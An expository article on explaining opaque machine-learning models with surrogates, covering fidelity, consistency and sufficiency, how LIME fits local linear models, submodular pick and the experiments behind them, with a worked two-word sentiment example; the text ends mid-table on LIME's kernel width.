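# Explaining opaque models with local surrogates, sufficient rules and decision trees

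## Surrogate models and what it means for one to be faithful

A surrogate model is a simple model built to explain a complicated one. The complicated model is usually an opaque model, or black box, which means that a person can give it an input and record the output but cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two reasons for this. The function may be too complicated for any human to understand, as with a deep neural network, or a company may keep it secret.

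A surrogate gets around both obstacles. Someone collects many inputs, queries the opaque model on each, fits the surrogate, a simpler model, to the outputs and reads the surrogate instead. Since its purpose is to match the opaque model, it can be wrong about the world and still be a good surrogate.

Methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs are called model-agnostic because they work on any model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, defended this approach partly because the explanation does not have to use the model's own features. For example, a text classifier may use word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, while its explanation uses the presence or absence of ordinary words. These human-readable features form the interpretable representation.

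Surrogates also differ in how much of the model they cover. A global surrogate imitates the model over all the inputs of interest, while a local one imitates it only near a single input and may be very inaccurate elsewhere. LIME, for example, fits a short list of weights around one prediction, and an anchor is a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same. Global and local surrogates can explain the same model differently. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature that matters a lot overall may not matter for a particular prediction, and vice versa.

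The usual global surrogate is a decision tree, a flow chart of tests such as "is the applicant over 50?". An input starts at the top (the root), follows one branch at each test, and ends at a leaf, which holds the answer. The depth of the tree is the largest number of tests on any path from the root to a leaf. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) note in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* that size and depth matter for different purposes. A reader can understand a small tree as a whole. A tree with thousands of leaves is too large for that, but if it is shallow, the few tests on one path still explain one prediction.

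### A two-word example

Suppose a sentiment model for film reviews bases its output on only two words, "not" and "bad". The output is a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as positive.

| "not" | "bad" | Output | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| absent | absent | 0.4 | negative |
| present | absent | 0.4 | negative |
| absent | present | 0.1 | negative |
| present | present | 0.9 | positive |

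Ribeiro and colleagues used the sentence "This is not bad." to argue that one prediction can be easy to explain even when the whole sentiment model is not. The table gives a version of that case small enough to check every explanation by hand. Later sections explain the function in the table with weights, a rule and a tree. To make the exercise realistic, we can imagine that the function is inside a large network and that nobody has seen the table.

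### Fidelity is agreement on some distribution of inputs

Fidelity measures how well a surrogate's outputs agree with the opaque model's. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, write it as

fidelity = 1 − E[ℓ(E(x), B(x))],

where B is the black box, E(x) is the explanation's output on input x, ℓ is a penalty for disagreement, and the outer E[…] takes the average over inputs x from a distribution p. If the penalty is 1 for a different class and 0 for the same class, fidelity is simply the share of inputs on which the two agree. For numerical outputs, researchers often use R² instead, roughly the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 34 works that compare outputs in some such way. For local surrogates the comparison covers only a neighbourhood of the explained input.

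The distribution p is easy to overlook, but it can completely change a surrogate's fidelity. Suppose 60% of reviews contain neither word, 20% contain only "not", 15% contain only "bad", and 5% contain both. A surrogate for the two-word model that always predicts "negative" is then 95% faithful. Its fidelity drops to 75% if the four combinations are tested equally often, and to zero if only reviews with both words are tested.

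A surrogate's fidelity can depend on the input distribution in real data too, so a fidelity score is close to meaningless unless that distribution is named. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small network on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income distribution, and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of about 0.65 both in that middle range and among the top 10% of incomes, but only 0.29 among the bottom 10%.

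### Fidelity is not accuracy

Accuracy is agreement with the true labels. The two-word model gives "A wonderful film" a score of 0.4 because the review contains neither of its words, so it wrongly classifies a positive review as negative. A faithful surrogate has to classify the review as negative too.

Eshbaugh's experiment on medical insurance costs shows that a surrogate can be faithful to a model without predicting the real outcomes well. The network predicted costs with an R² of 0.87, and an ordinary linear regression on the same task reached 0.78. A linear surrogate of the network had an R² of 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the actual costs. On the training data, a linear surrogate can at best tie with the regression, because least squares finds the linear model with the smallest squared error. But the gap here is large enough that someone who wanted to know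 what drives insurance costs would have done better to read the regression than the surrogate.

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher", and it can be accurate without being faithful to the teacher. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, trained a student image-recognition network to copy a teacher with the same architecture, using small photographs in 100 classes. With little distillation data, the student was more accurate than the teacher, so it must have copied the teacher imperfectly, because a perfect copy would be equally accurate. When they added synthetic images, agreement between the two models rose but the student's accuracy fell, and agreement on the test set still stayed below 80%.

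Lack of capacity cannot explain this failure, since the teacher's own weights would have been a perfect solution for the student. Stanton and colleagues attribute it mostly to optimisation, because training settles on a different, worse solution. The failure is not universal, since a much smaller network trained on handwritten digits reached over 99% agreement once it had enough examples.

They also warn that a fidelity score partly reflects how accurate the two models are. Two models that are right on 75% and 95% of a test set must agree on at least 70% of it, even if they are unrelated. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained control students on a different teacher and measured how well those matched the original teacher. The controls often did nearly as well as the student trained on that teacher. So whether 85% fidelity is impressive depends on what an unrelated but competent model would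 score.

Later studies of distillation disagree about how closely a student's accuracy tracks its agreement with the teacher. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The smallest improved by up to 10% on average, but on mathematical tasks they found no significant correlation between accuracy and agreement. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between agreement and the gain from distillation when a network learns from a copy of its own architecture on limited data, although agreement also fell short of 100% there.

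### The same answers for different reasons

Even perfect fidelity doesn't show that a surrogate reaches its answers the way the model does. Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately built an example in which the two differed. Their "black box" was a set of rules for bail decisions that used race and gender. Their explanation could not use either feature and relied on prior jail terms and missed court dates instead, but it agreed with the black box on 98.2% of held-out defendants.

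They showed law students either the model's actual rules or the explanation, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the rules, 9% said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw the explanation. Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap that wide.

The trick works because other facts about a defendant carry much of the information in race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani also give a simpler example, in which two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal. The black box tests whether x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation tests whether x₁ ≥ 0. They always agree, even though they share no features. If x₁ and x₂ become independent, with each equally likely to be positive or negative, agreement falls to 50%.

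An explanation can also make the opposite error and include a feature the model does not use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS is probably not linear and may not depend on race beyond its correlation with those two factors, a possibility that the surrogate alone could neither confirm nor rule out.

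Models can agree on answers but differ on reasons even when nobody designed them to. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Surrogate Fidelity*, using eleven language models and a set of yes/no reading questions. They use "surrogate" more loosely, for an existing open model that stands in for a closed one. They deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much each model's output changed. For the median pair of models, the r² was 0.718 between outputs but only 0.451 between the effects of the deletions. Some of this difference comes from the free agreement described above. The gap narrows among questions with the same correct answer, and it can reverse where both models answered correctly.

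A surrogate that keeps most of the original model's machinery can still produce different outputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to match brackets, then simplified only the vectors that determine which earlier brackets the model attends to. With those vectors cut to four dimensions, the simplified copy matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar bracket patterns. It diverged considerably on new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly.

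Both kinds of mismatch show up when the inputs change, so an explanation can be tested by changing them. *Position* (2026) argues that an explanation that captures a real mechanism should still predict the model's behaviour after a controlled shift that preserves the mechanism and breaks the competing shortcuts. The bail explanation would probably fail this test, but fidelity on the original data cannot detect the problem.

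### Consistency and sufficiency

Fidelity compares two models, but many local explanations are not quite models. "Because the photo contains a zebra" is a reason for the label "savannah", but it gives no output for photos without zebras. Dasgupta and colleagues proposed two measures that apply to such explanations. Let f(x) be the model's prediction on x, e(x) the explanation for that prediction, and x′ a second input from the distribution on which the system will run.

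- Consistency at x is the probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ receives the same explanation as x.
- Sufficiency at x is the probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that the explanation e(x) is true of x′, whatever explanation x′ itself receives.

Averaging over x gives a global score for each. The two scores differ in the two-word model. Suppose an explainer gives "contains 'bad'" for reviews with only that word, "contains 'not' and 'bad'" for reviews with both, and "does not contain 'bad'" for the rest. Each explanation is given for only one class, so consistency is 1. But "contains 'bad'" is also true of reviews with both words, which the model classes as positive. With the review shares from earlier, sufficiency at a review with only "bad" is 15/20, or 0.75, and global sufficiency is about 0.96.

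For a decision tree, the two measures are equal because every input falls into exactly one leaf and the path to that leaf is the input's explanation. Both are the chance that two inputs from the same leaf get the same prediction from the model. This is slightly stricter than ordinary fidelity. For example, a tree with the single test "contains 'bad'?" and the answer "negative" at both leaves has a fidelity of 0.95 and a consistency of 0.925.

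For anchors, local sufficiency equals precision, the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the explained input. Linear explanations such as LIME's often come without a stated region in which they hold, so it is unclear which other inputs they apply to, and Dasgupta and colleagues assess only their consistency.

These scores can also be misleading when estimated on real data. The researchers trained a linear sentiment model on film reviews and compared four ways of highlighting words as an explanation. Highlighting the word with the largest weight scored 0.69 for consistency and 0.71 for sufficiency. Anchors, which has no access to the weights, scored 0.54 and 0.61, and always highlighting the first word scored 0.37 and 0.48. The fourth method highlighted every word, which is perfectly faithful by definition, but both its estimated scores were 0 because no two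 reviews shared an explanation that could be compared.

Large trees have a milder form of the same problem. Dasgupta and colleagues used a tree with 2,048 leaves as its own explanation, so the true score was 1, but they still needed 4,300 samples before the estimate reached 0.9.

### Short and faithful pull apart

Highlighting every word is the extreme case of a general problem, which is that a complete description of the model is faithful but unreadable, and a short one must leave something out. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. Rudin uses the same point to object to explaining opaque models at all, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary.

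Rao (2025) formalizes this point in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest computer program that computes the function f. If an explanation g has K(g) smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then g and f must differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not exceed K(g) by more than that constant.

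The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because a single differing input satisfies it, and a surrogate that errs once in a billion cases is good enough for most purposes. It also concerns the shortest possible program, and a network's size is a poor guide to that program's length. If a network with a billion parameters computed the two-word function, the four rows of the table would still describe its behaviour completely. Rudin's argument needs the same qualification, since two models that give the same outputs can differ greatly in length.

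A real sentiment model is unlikely to have a surrogate that is both short and faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the size of the vocabulary alone rules out a short set of rules or a small tree that is accurate enough, even without considering how words such as "not" change the meaning of others. A short surrogate may also leave out cases that are rare but important. The two-word surrogate "always negative" is 95% faithful on the reviews above and leaves out only "not bad".

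## How LIME fits a linear model around one prediction

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains one prediction with a short list of weighted features. In the 2016 paper that introduced it, Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that predicts that a patient has flu. LIME's explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. The weights come from a linear surrogate that LIME fits to the model's outputs on altered copies of the patient's record.

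### Altered copies of one input

LIME first splits the input into components that a person can recognise. In a text these are the words, and in an image they are superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. LIME then makes many copies of the input, often thousands, each with some components missing. For each copy, it randomly picks how many components to keep and then which ones. For example, "This is not bad." might become "This bad" or just "not".

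LIME represents each copy as a list of ones and zeros, z′, that records which components the copy still has. The list for the original input is all ones. LIME then puts the copy into the form the opaque model accepts, z, and runs the model on it to get an output f(z). For a classifier, f(z) is normally the probability of a single class, so each class needs its own explanation.

For images, LIME makes copies of the original, each with a different set of superpixels painted grey. In O'Reilly's *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, the original is a photograph of a tree frog, and the classifier gives each copy a probability of containing a tree frog. The finished explanation shows the superpixels with the largest positive weights and greys out everything else.

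Data in a table needs a different approach, because it is not obvious what removing someone's age would mean. According to the LIME software package's documentation, the program draws new values for a category such as occupation in the proportions found in the training data, and it counts the component as present when the copy has the same value as the original. By default it also cuts numerical columns into quarters, so a component might be "income in the top quarter".

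For text, an explanation can only include words from the input. In the two-word sentiment model, removing words from "A wonderful film" never changes its score of 0.4, so every weight is zero. These weights are correct for removing words, but they don't show that adding "bad" lowers the score to 0.1.

### The objective

LIME chooses its explanation by solving

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ].

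Here x is the input, f is the opaque model, and G is a family of simple models. The explanation ξ(x) is the member g of that family with the smallest total of two penalties. L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. The formula allows many kinds of surrogate. G could contain decision trees, for example, with depth as the measure of complexity. In their experiments, though, Ribeiro and colleagues used only linear models, which have the form

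g(z′) = w · z′.

So g adds up the weights of the components that are present. The formula has no constant term, but the software package and the worked example below both fit one.

The penalty for a bad match is a weighted sum of squared errors over all the copies:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]².

The factor π_x(z) is the proximity kernel, which makes errors on copies close to the original count for more. It is

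π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. Ribeiro and colleagues used cosine distance for text and ordinary straight-line distance for images.

If LIME computes cosine distance on the lists of ones and zeros, a copy that keeps k of a sentence's d words is at a distance of 1 − √(k/d) from the original. For the four-word sentence "This is not bad.", with σ set to 0.25, the kernel gives the original a weight of 1, a copy missing one word 0.75, a copy missing two 0.25, and a copy missing three 0.02. The weight depends only on how many words are missing, so deleting "not", which reverses the meaning, counts as no bigger a change than deleting "This".

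The complexity penalty Ω is zero if g has at most K non-zero weights and infinite if it has more. LIME therefore looks for the linear model that best fits the weighted copies while using no more than K features. K is supposed to match the number of features the reader can take in, and the experiments used 6 or 10.

### Choosing the K features

To guarantee the best K features, LIME would have to compare every set of that size. A text with 100 different words has about 17 trillion sets of ten, so LIME uses an approximation that Ribeiro and colleagues call K-Lasso.

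Lasso is a form of linear regression that adds a penalty for the total size of the weights, which forces many of them to be exactly zero. A strong enough penalty makes them all zero. LIME weakens the penalty until K features have nonzero weights. It then discards the Lasso weights, which the penalty has shrunk, and fits new weights for those features by least squares.

LIME can select features without lasso. In a companion paper, Ribeiro and colleagues also allow forward selection, which adds one feature at a time, or "some other method". The LIME package uses forward selection by default for explanations of up to six features. For longer ones, it fits a model with all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. The package also replaces plain least squares with ridge regression, which shrinks large weights a little. Two LIME explanations may therefore come from somewhat different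 calculations.

The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends mainly on how many copies it makes and how long the opaque model takes to process each one. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 copies, to explain a prediction by a random forest, a model that here averaged 1,000 decision trees. Explaining one prediction by Inception, Google's image-recognition network, took about ten minutes.

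Ribeiro and colleagues describe two ways that even a well-chosen linear surrogate can fail. First, its components may be unable to express what the model responds to. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, which no set of patches captures. Second, the model may be so far from linear, even close to the input, that no list of weights fits it. They recommend measuring how well the surrogate matches the model on the altered copies and showing the user the result, which the software package returns as an R².

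### The two-word model

The two-word model is a case of the second failure. "This is not bad." has four words, which makes 16 possible copies if the full sentence and the empty one both count. "This" and "is" have no effect on the output, so the copies fall into four equal groups, one for each combination of "not" and "bad". If all the copies have equal weight, the best linear fit is

g = 0.2 + 0.4 · not + 0.1 · bad,

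where "not" and "bad" stand for 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent.

| "not" | "bad" | Model | Surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| absent | absent | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| present | absent | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| absent | present | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| present | present | 0.9 | 0.7 |

If all copies of the sentence count equally, the fit is easy to check by hand. The model's average output is 0.65 when "not" is present and 0.25 when it is absent, so the word's weight is 0.4. For "bad", the averages are 0.5 and 0.4, so its weight is 0.1. LIME's own kernel would count copies close to the full sentence more heavily, and the kernel's width affects the words' weights.

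The surrogate is off by 0.2 in every row. Its squared errors add up to 0.16, and the model's outputs have a total squared variation of 0.33 around their mean, so R² is 1 − 0.16/0.33, or about 0.52. The surrogate matches the model's class in three of the four rows. The exception is the text with "not" but no "bad", which scores 0.6 (positive) under the surrogate and 0.4 (negative) under the model.

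The positive weight on "bad" looks odd, because on its own the word lowers the model's score from 0.4 to 0.1. An exact formula for the model shows where it comes from:

f = 0.4 − 0.3 · bad + 0.8 · not · bad.

On its own, "not" has no effect on the prediction and "bad" lowers it by 0.3, but the combination adds 0.8 on top of these separate effects. A linear surrogate has no term for the pair, so least squares splits the 0.8 equally between the words. This gives "not" a weight of 0.4 instead of 0, and "bad" a weight of 0.1 instead of −0.3.

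Ribeiro and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network. They used LIME to explain why an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence word by word, classed "This is not bad." as positive. Both "not" and "bad" received positive weights, which they attribute to the network relying on the two words together. The weights are a reasonable description of this one sentence, since removing either word makes it negative, as in the two-word model.

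The weights can mislead a reader who applies them to another sentence. Someone who sees that "not" has a weight of +0.4 would expect it to make the prediction more positive for a review that doesn't contain "bad", but it doesn't. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, propose anchors partly to prevent this kind of mistake.

R² can also understate how much a word matters to the prediction. With K = 1, LIME would drop "bad" and keep only "not", and R² would fall only from 0.52 to 0.48. Yet deleting "bad" from "This is not bad." lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.4 and changes the class.

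### Submodular pick

Each explanation covers one prediction, but a user deciding whether to deploy a model needs a broader view. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing the user several explanations that together represent the model. Their method, submodular pick, chooses B explanations, where B is the most they assume the user has the patience to read.

It begins by explaining every input in a collection. Let w_ij be the weight of feature j in the explanation of input i. The overall importance of the feature is

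I_j = √(Σ_i |w_ij|),

so a feature that appears in many explanations scores highly. The coverage of a set V of explanations is the sum of I_j over all the features that appear in at least one of them. A feature counts once, however many of the chosen explanations contain it. The aim is to find the set of at most B explanations with the highest coverage.

Suppose there are five explanations, in which every listed word has a weight of 1:

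| Review | Words in its explanation |
| --- | --- |
| A | bad, plot |
| B | bad, plot |
| C | bad, plot, slow |
| D | bad |
| E | funny |

"Bad" appears four times and has an importance of 2. "Plot" appears three times and has an importance of 1.73, and "slow" and "funny" have 1 each. The method picks review C first because it has the highest coverage, 4.73. A, B and D then add no coverage because C already contains all their words. E adds 1, so the method picks it second, even though its explanation shares no words with the other four.

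At each step, this greedy procedure picks the explanation that adds the most coverage. Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for large collections. But coverage is submodular, meaning an explanation never adds more coverage to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. The greedy procedure therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

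The guarantee concerns which words the user sees, but the same word can have opposite effects in different reviews. For a review that contains "bad" without "not", LIME gives "bad" a weight of −0.3 in the two-word model. For "This is not bad." the equal-weight fit gives it +0.1. The explanation of "This is not bad." covers both words, so submodular pick chooses it first, and the review with only "bad" then adds no coverage. A user who saw only the first explanation would conclude that "bad" makes reviews slightly more positive, even though "bad" appears without "not" three times as often as with it in the review shares assumed earlier. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that local explanations can be inconsistent with one another because a flexible model uses a feature differently depending on the other features, but the coverage formula ignores the sign of the weights.

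The method also needs features that recur across inputs, as words do. A superpixel in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another, so the researchers left images for future work.

### Experiments with simulated users

Most of the numerical tests used reviews of books and DVDs, with 2,000 reviews of each kind, 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. The models classified them as positive or negative, and the explanations listed up to ten words. Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with three other ways of choosing the words:

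- The "greedy" method removes the word that contributes most to the prediction, then the next, until the prediction changes or it has removed ten.
- The "Parzen" method fits a smooth surrogate to the whole model and picks the words to which that surrogate is most sensitive near the input.
- The random method picks ten words by chance.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested whether LIME finds the words a model uses by applying it to models for which those words were known. These were logistic regressions and decision trees trained to use at most ten words for any review. The test measured the share of those words that appeared in each explanation. LIME found over 90% on average for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. The greedy method found less than half of the words in the decision trees, because removing one word at a time from a tree's input often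 leaves its output unchanged.

This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but much weaker evidence that it works on deep networks, since every model in the test was already readable and a deep network may respond to thousands of words in combination. The score also measures only whether the explanation lists the right words. LIME's explanation of "This is not bad." would get a perfect score for listing "not" and "bad", even though its surrogate misclassifies every text that has "not" without "bad".

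Another test measured whether an explanation helps a user decide which predictions to trust. In each run, the researchers declared a random quarter of the words untrustworthy. If deleting those words from a review changed the model's prediction, they labelled the prediction untrustworthy. A simulated user then tried to guess the label from the explanation alone. With LIME or Parzen, the user subtracted the weights of the untrustworthy words and checked whether the surrogate's prediction changed. The greedy and random methods supply no weights, so the user rejected any prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy word.

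Ribeiro and colleagues scored each method by F1, which combines the share of accepted predictions that were trustworthy with the share of trustworthy predictions that the user accepted. They tested each method on four kinds of model and both sets of reviews, and averaged the scores over 100 runs for each combination.

| Method | Lowest average F1 | Highest average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 91.8 | 96.7 |
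| Parzen | 81.7 | 94.3 |
| Greedy | 45.0 | 58.1 |
| Random | 14.2 | 14.8 |

The large gap between LIME and the bottom two rows is partly due to the rules. If a quarter of the words are untrustworthy, about 94% of random ten-word lists contain at least one of them, so the simulated user rejects nearly everything. Parzen is the fairer comparison because it was judged by the same rule as LIME. LIME scored higher every time, but the closest scores were 96.2 and 94.3, for a random forest trained on book reviews.

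Unlike the recall test, this one included models that nobody could read, such as a random forest of 1,000 trees whose inputs were averaged word embeddings. The other three models were logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that can draw curved boundaries between classes. None of the four was a deep network. The test also defines trust by deleting words, which is how LIME generates its data, so a high score mainly shows that the surrogate predicts the effect of deletions well.

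The last simulation was about choosing between two models when validation accuracy could not show which was better. The researchers added ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so it looked informative. In the test data, each appeared in 10% of both classes, so it was useless. They then trained pairs of random forests, with 30 trees each, until they had a pair with validation accuracies within 0.1 percentage points of each other but test accuracies at least 5 points apart.

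The simulated user looked at B explanations from each forest, marked any artificial words in them as untrustworthy, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on the marked words. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the right choice more often than the greedy method, and LIME with submodular pick did best. Submodular pick's advantage over a random choice of explanations was largest when the user saw only a few. Parzen did only slightly better than guessing. But the simulated user always recognised artificial words on sight, and real users may not.

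### Experiments with people

The human experiments on LIME used an SVM trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The SVM reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the email headers. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class.

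To find out how much this mattered, they collected 819 web pages on each subject and tested the classifier on them. Its accuracy was 57.3%, not far above chance. The researchers then removed many of the misleading words by hand and trained a second SVM, which scored 69.0% on the web pages. Its accuracy on the held-out newsgroup posts was only 88.6%, so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

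Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then judged which classifier would do better in the real world. They knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants, who each saw explanations for six posts, with six words per explanation. With LIME and submodular pick, 89% chose the better classifier, compared with 68% with the greedy method and randomly chosen posts. Submodular pick improved the results for both methods, and LIME beat greedy whichever way the posts were chosen.

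In a follow-up, workers tried to repair the worse classifier by crossing out words they considered irrelevant. Ten people each saw ten explanations, each listing ten words, and marked words for deletion, which produced ten new classifiers. Five people then worked on each of those, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 final classifiers. Average accuracy on the web pages, which the workers had never seen, rose from 57% to about 74%, higher than that of the researchers' own cleaned version. Each chain of three people took just under 11 minutes and removed about 200 words when submodular pick chose the posts, or 157 when the posts were chosen at random.

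These are the most practical results in the paper because people found a real flaw and fixed it. However, the flaw was unusually easy to see, since it consisted of single words that obviously had nothing to do with religion, and LIME produces a list of single words. The classifier was also an SVM that worked on individual words. A deep network could fail because of how it combines sensible words, and crossing words off a list would not reveal or repair that.

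The best-known experiment used photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, one was a husky on snow that the classifier called a wolf, and one was a wolf without snow that it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student's answers mentioned snow or the background.

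| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues note that the sample is small. The study also had no control group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from having a second look. Still, going from 12 to 25 is a big shift, and a second look probably doesn't explain most of it.

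The wolf classifier came closer to a deep network than any other model in the numerical tests, but it was only a logistic regression on the outputs of an early layer of Inception. The flaw the students had to find also covered a large, recognisable part of the picture. The experiment therefore shows that LIME can expose a crude shortcut in an image model, but not how often it would find a subtle one or whether it would give a false alarm for a model that works properly.

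### Examples from deep networks

The original evidence for LIME on complete deep networks consists of individual examples. In one, Inception's top three predictions for a photograph were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). The guitar was acoustic. LIME highlighted the fretboard as evidence for "electric guitar", and Ribeiro and colleagues argue that this makes the network more trustworthy because its mistake was reasonable.

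That argument assumes the explanation is faithful, and the picture alone is not enough to establish that. A fretboard is a plausible reason to see an electric guitar, but nobody had an independent record of what Inception responded to, whereas the researchers had one for the ten-word models. They also give no fidelity score for the example.

Inception ranked "pool table" second for the tree frog photograph, and LIME highlighted patches containing the frog's hands and eyes. O'Reilly's article explains that these look like billiard balls, especially against a green background. Here too, LIME supplied only the patches, and the article's explanation of why they mattered is a human guess.

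## What counts as local, and when a linear surrogate misleads

A local surrogate has to match the model near one input, and someone has to decide what "near" means. In LIME, that depends on which altered copies of the input it makes and how much each copy counts in the fit. No single setting is correct, because different settings suit different questions about the model. The choice can change an explanation a lot, and some choices make it plainly wrong.

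### The two-word model with a narrower kernel

The equal-weight fit to "This is not bad." gave "not" a weight of 0.4 and "bad" a weight of 0.1. Now suppose that a copy counts for less the more it has lost. The original counts 1, a copy without "not" or without "bad" counts 0.25, and a copy without both counts 0.0625. (We can ignore "This" and "is".) The best linear fit becomes

g = −0.11 + 0.64 · not + 0.34 · bad.

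Samples containing a given word now make up 80% of the total weight, instead of half. Each word's least-squares coefficient therefore includes 80% of the model's 0.8 bonus for the pair, or 0.64. "Bad" also has its own effect of −0.3, so its coefficient is 0.34.

| Effect of each missing word on a copy's weight | "not" | "bad" | R² on the weighted copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
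| Divides it by 4 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Reduces it almost to 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Almost 1 |

The last row gives the exact effects of deleting one word from the full sentence. Without "not" the output falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and without "bad" it falls to 0.4. So a very narrow kernel measures the effect of deleting a single word, while a wide one averages over texts missing much more of the sentence. Either can be worth knowing, but a reader who sees only the weights cannot tell which one they describe.

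The surrogate in the second row has a higher R², but it fits worse than the original when all four combinations count equally, with an R² of 0.10 against 0.52. For a text with neither word, it predicts −0.11, which is not a possible output, while the model gives 0.4.

### What LIME's weights converge to

LIME estimates its weights from random copies of the text, and the weights converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) derives a formula for those values. For "This is not bad." with LIME's default sampling and kernel, the formula gives 0.51 for "not", 0.21 for "bad", and −0.06 each for "This" and "is".

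The last two should be zero, since the model ignores both words. They are nonzero because LIME first draws the number of words to remove, so the presence of one word carries some information about the others. The linear fit then uses the irrelevant words to compensate slightly for the missing "not and bad" term. This effect shrinks in longer texts.

Most of Mardaoui and Garreau's findings are reassuring. If a model only checks whether one word is present, LIME gives that word a weight of 1 and every other word 0. If it checks for several words together, those words get much larger weights than the rest. LIME is also additive, meaning its explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of its explanations of each. Its explanation of a random forest is therefore the average of its explanations of the trees.

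Their proof that the weights settle requires far more copies than LIME needs in practice. The required number includes a factor of exp(10/σ²), where σ is the kernel width, and at the default width of 0.25 that factor alone is about 10⁶⁹. But when they ran LIME 100 times with 5,000 copies on a restaurant review of 35 distinct words, the results matched the formula well.

They are less satisfied with the kernel width, which can change the sign of a word's weight. In one review, "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width, and they call the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

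### How a feature can vanish

For data in tables, the kernel width can make LIME miss a feature that the model uses. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved this for the simplest possible case, a model that is itself linear. The component for a numerical feature is the range that contains the original's value. Their formula for the weight of feature j can be written as

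w_j = a_j · (average of x_j inside the range − average of x_j outside it),

where a_j is the model's slope for that feature, and nearby copies count for more in both averages. A feature that the model ignores has a slope of zero, so its weight is also zero, as it should be. But the difference in brackets depends on the kernel width, and it can be zero or negative.

Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the model's output is 10x, and the explained input has x = 0.5. If LIME divides the feature into quartiles, the input falls in the one from 0 to 0.67.

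| Kernel width | LIME's weight for x |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −2.7 |

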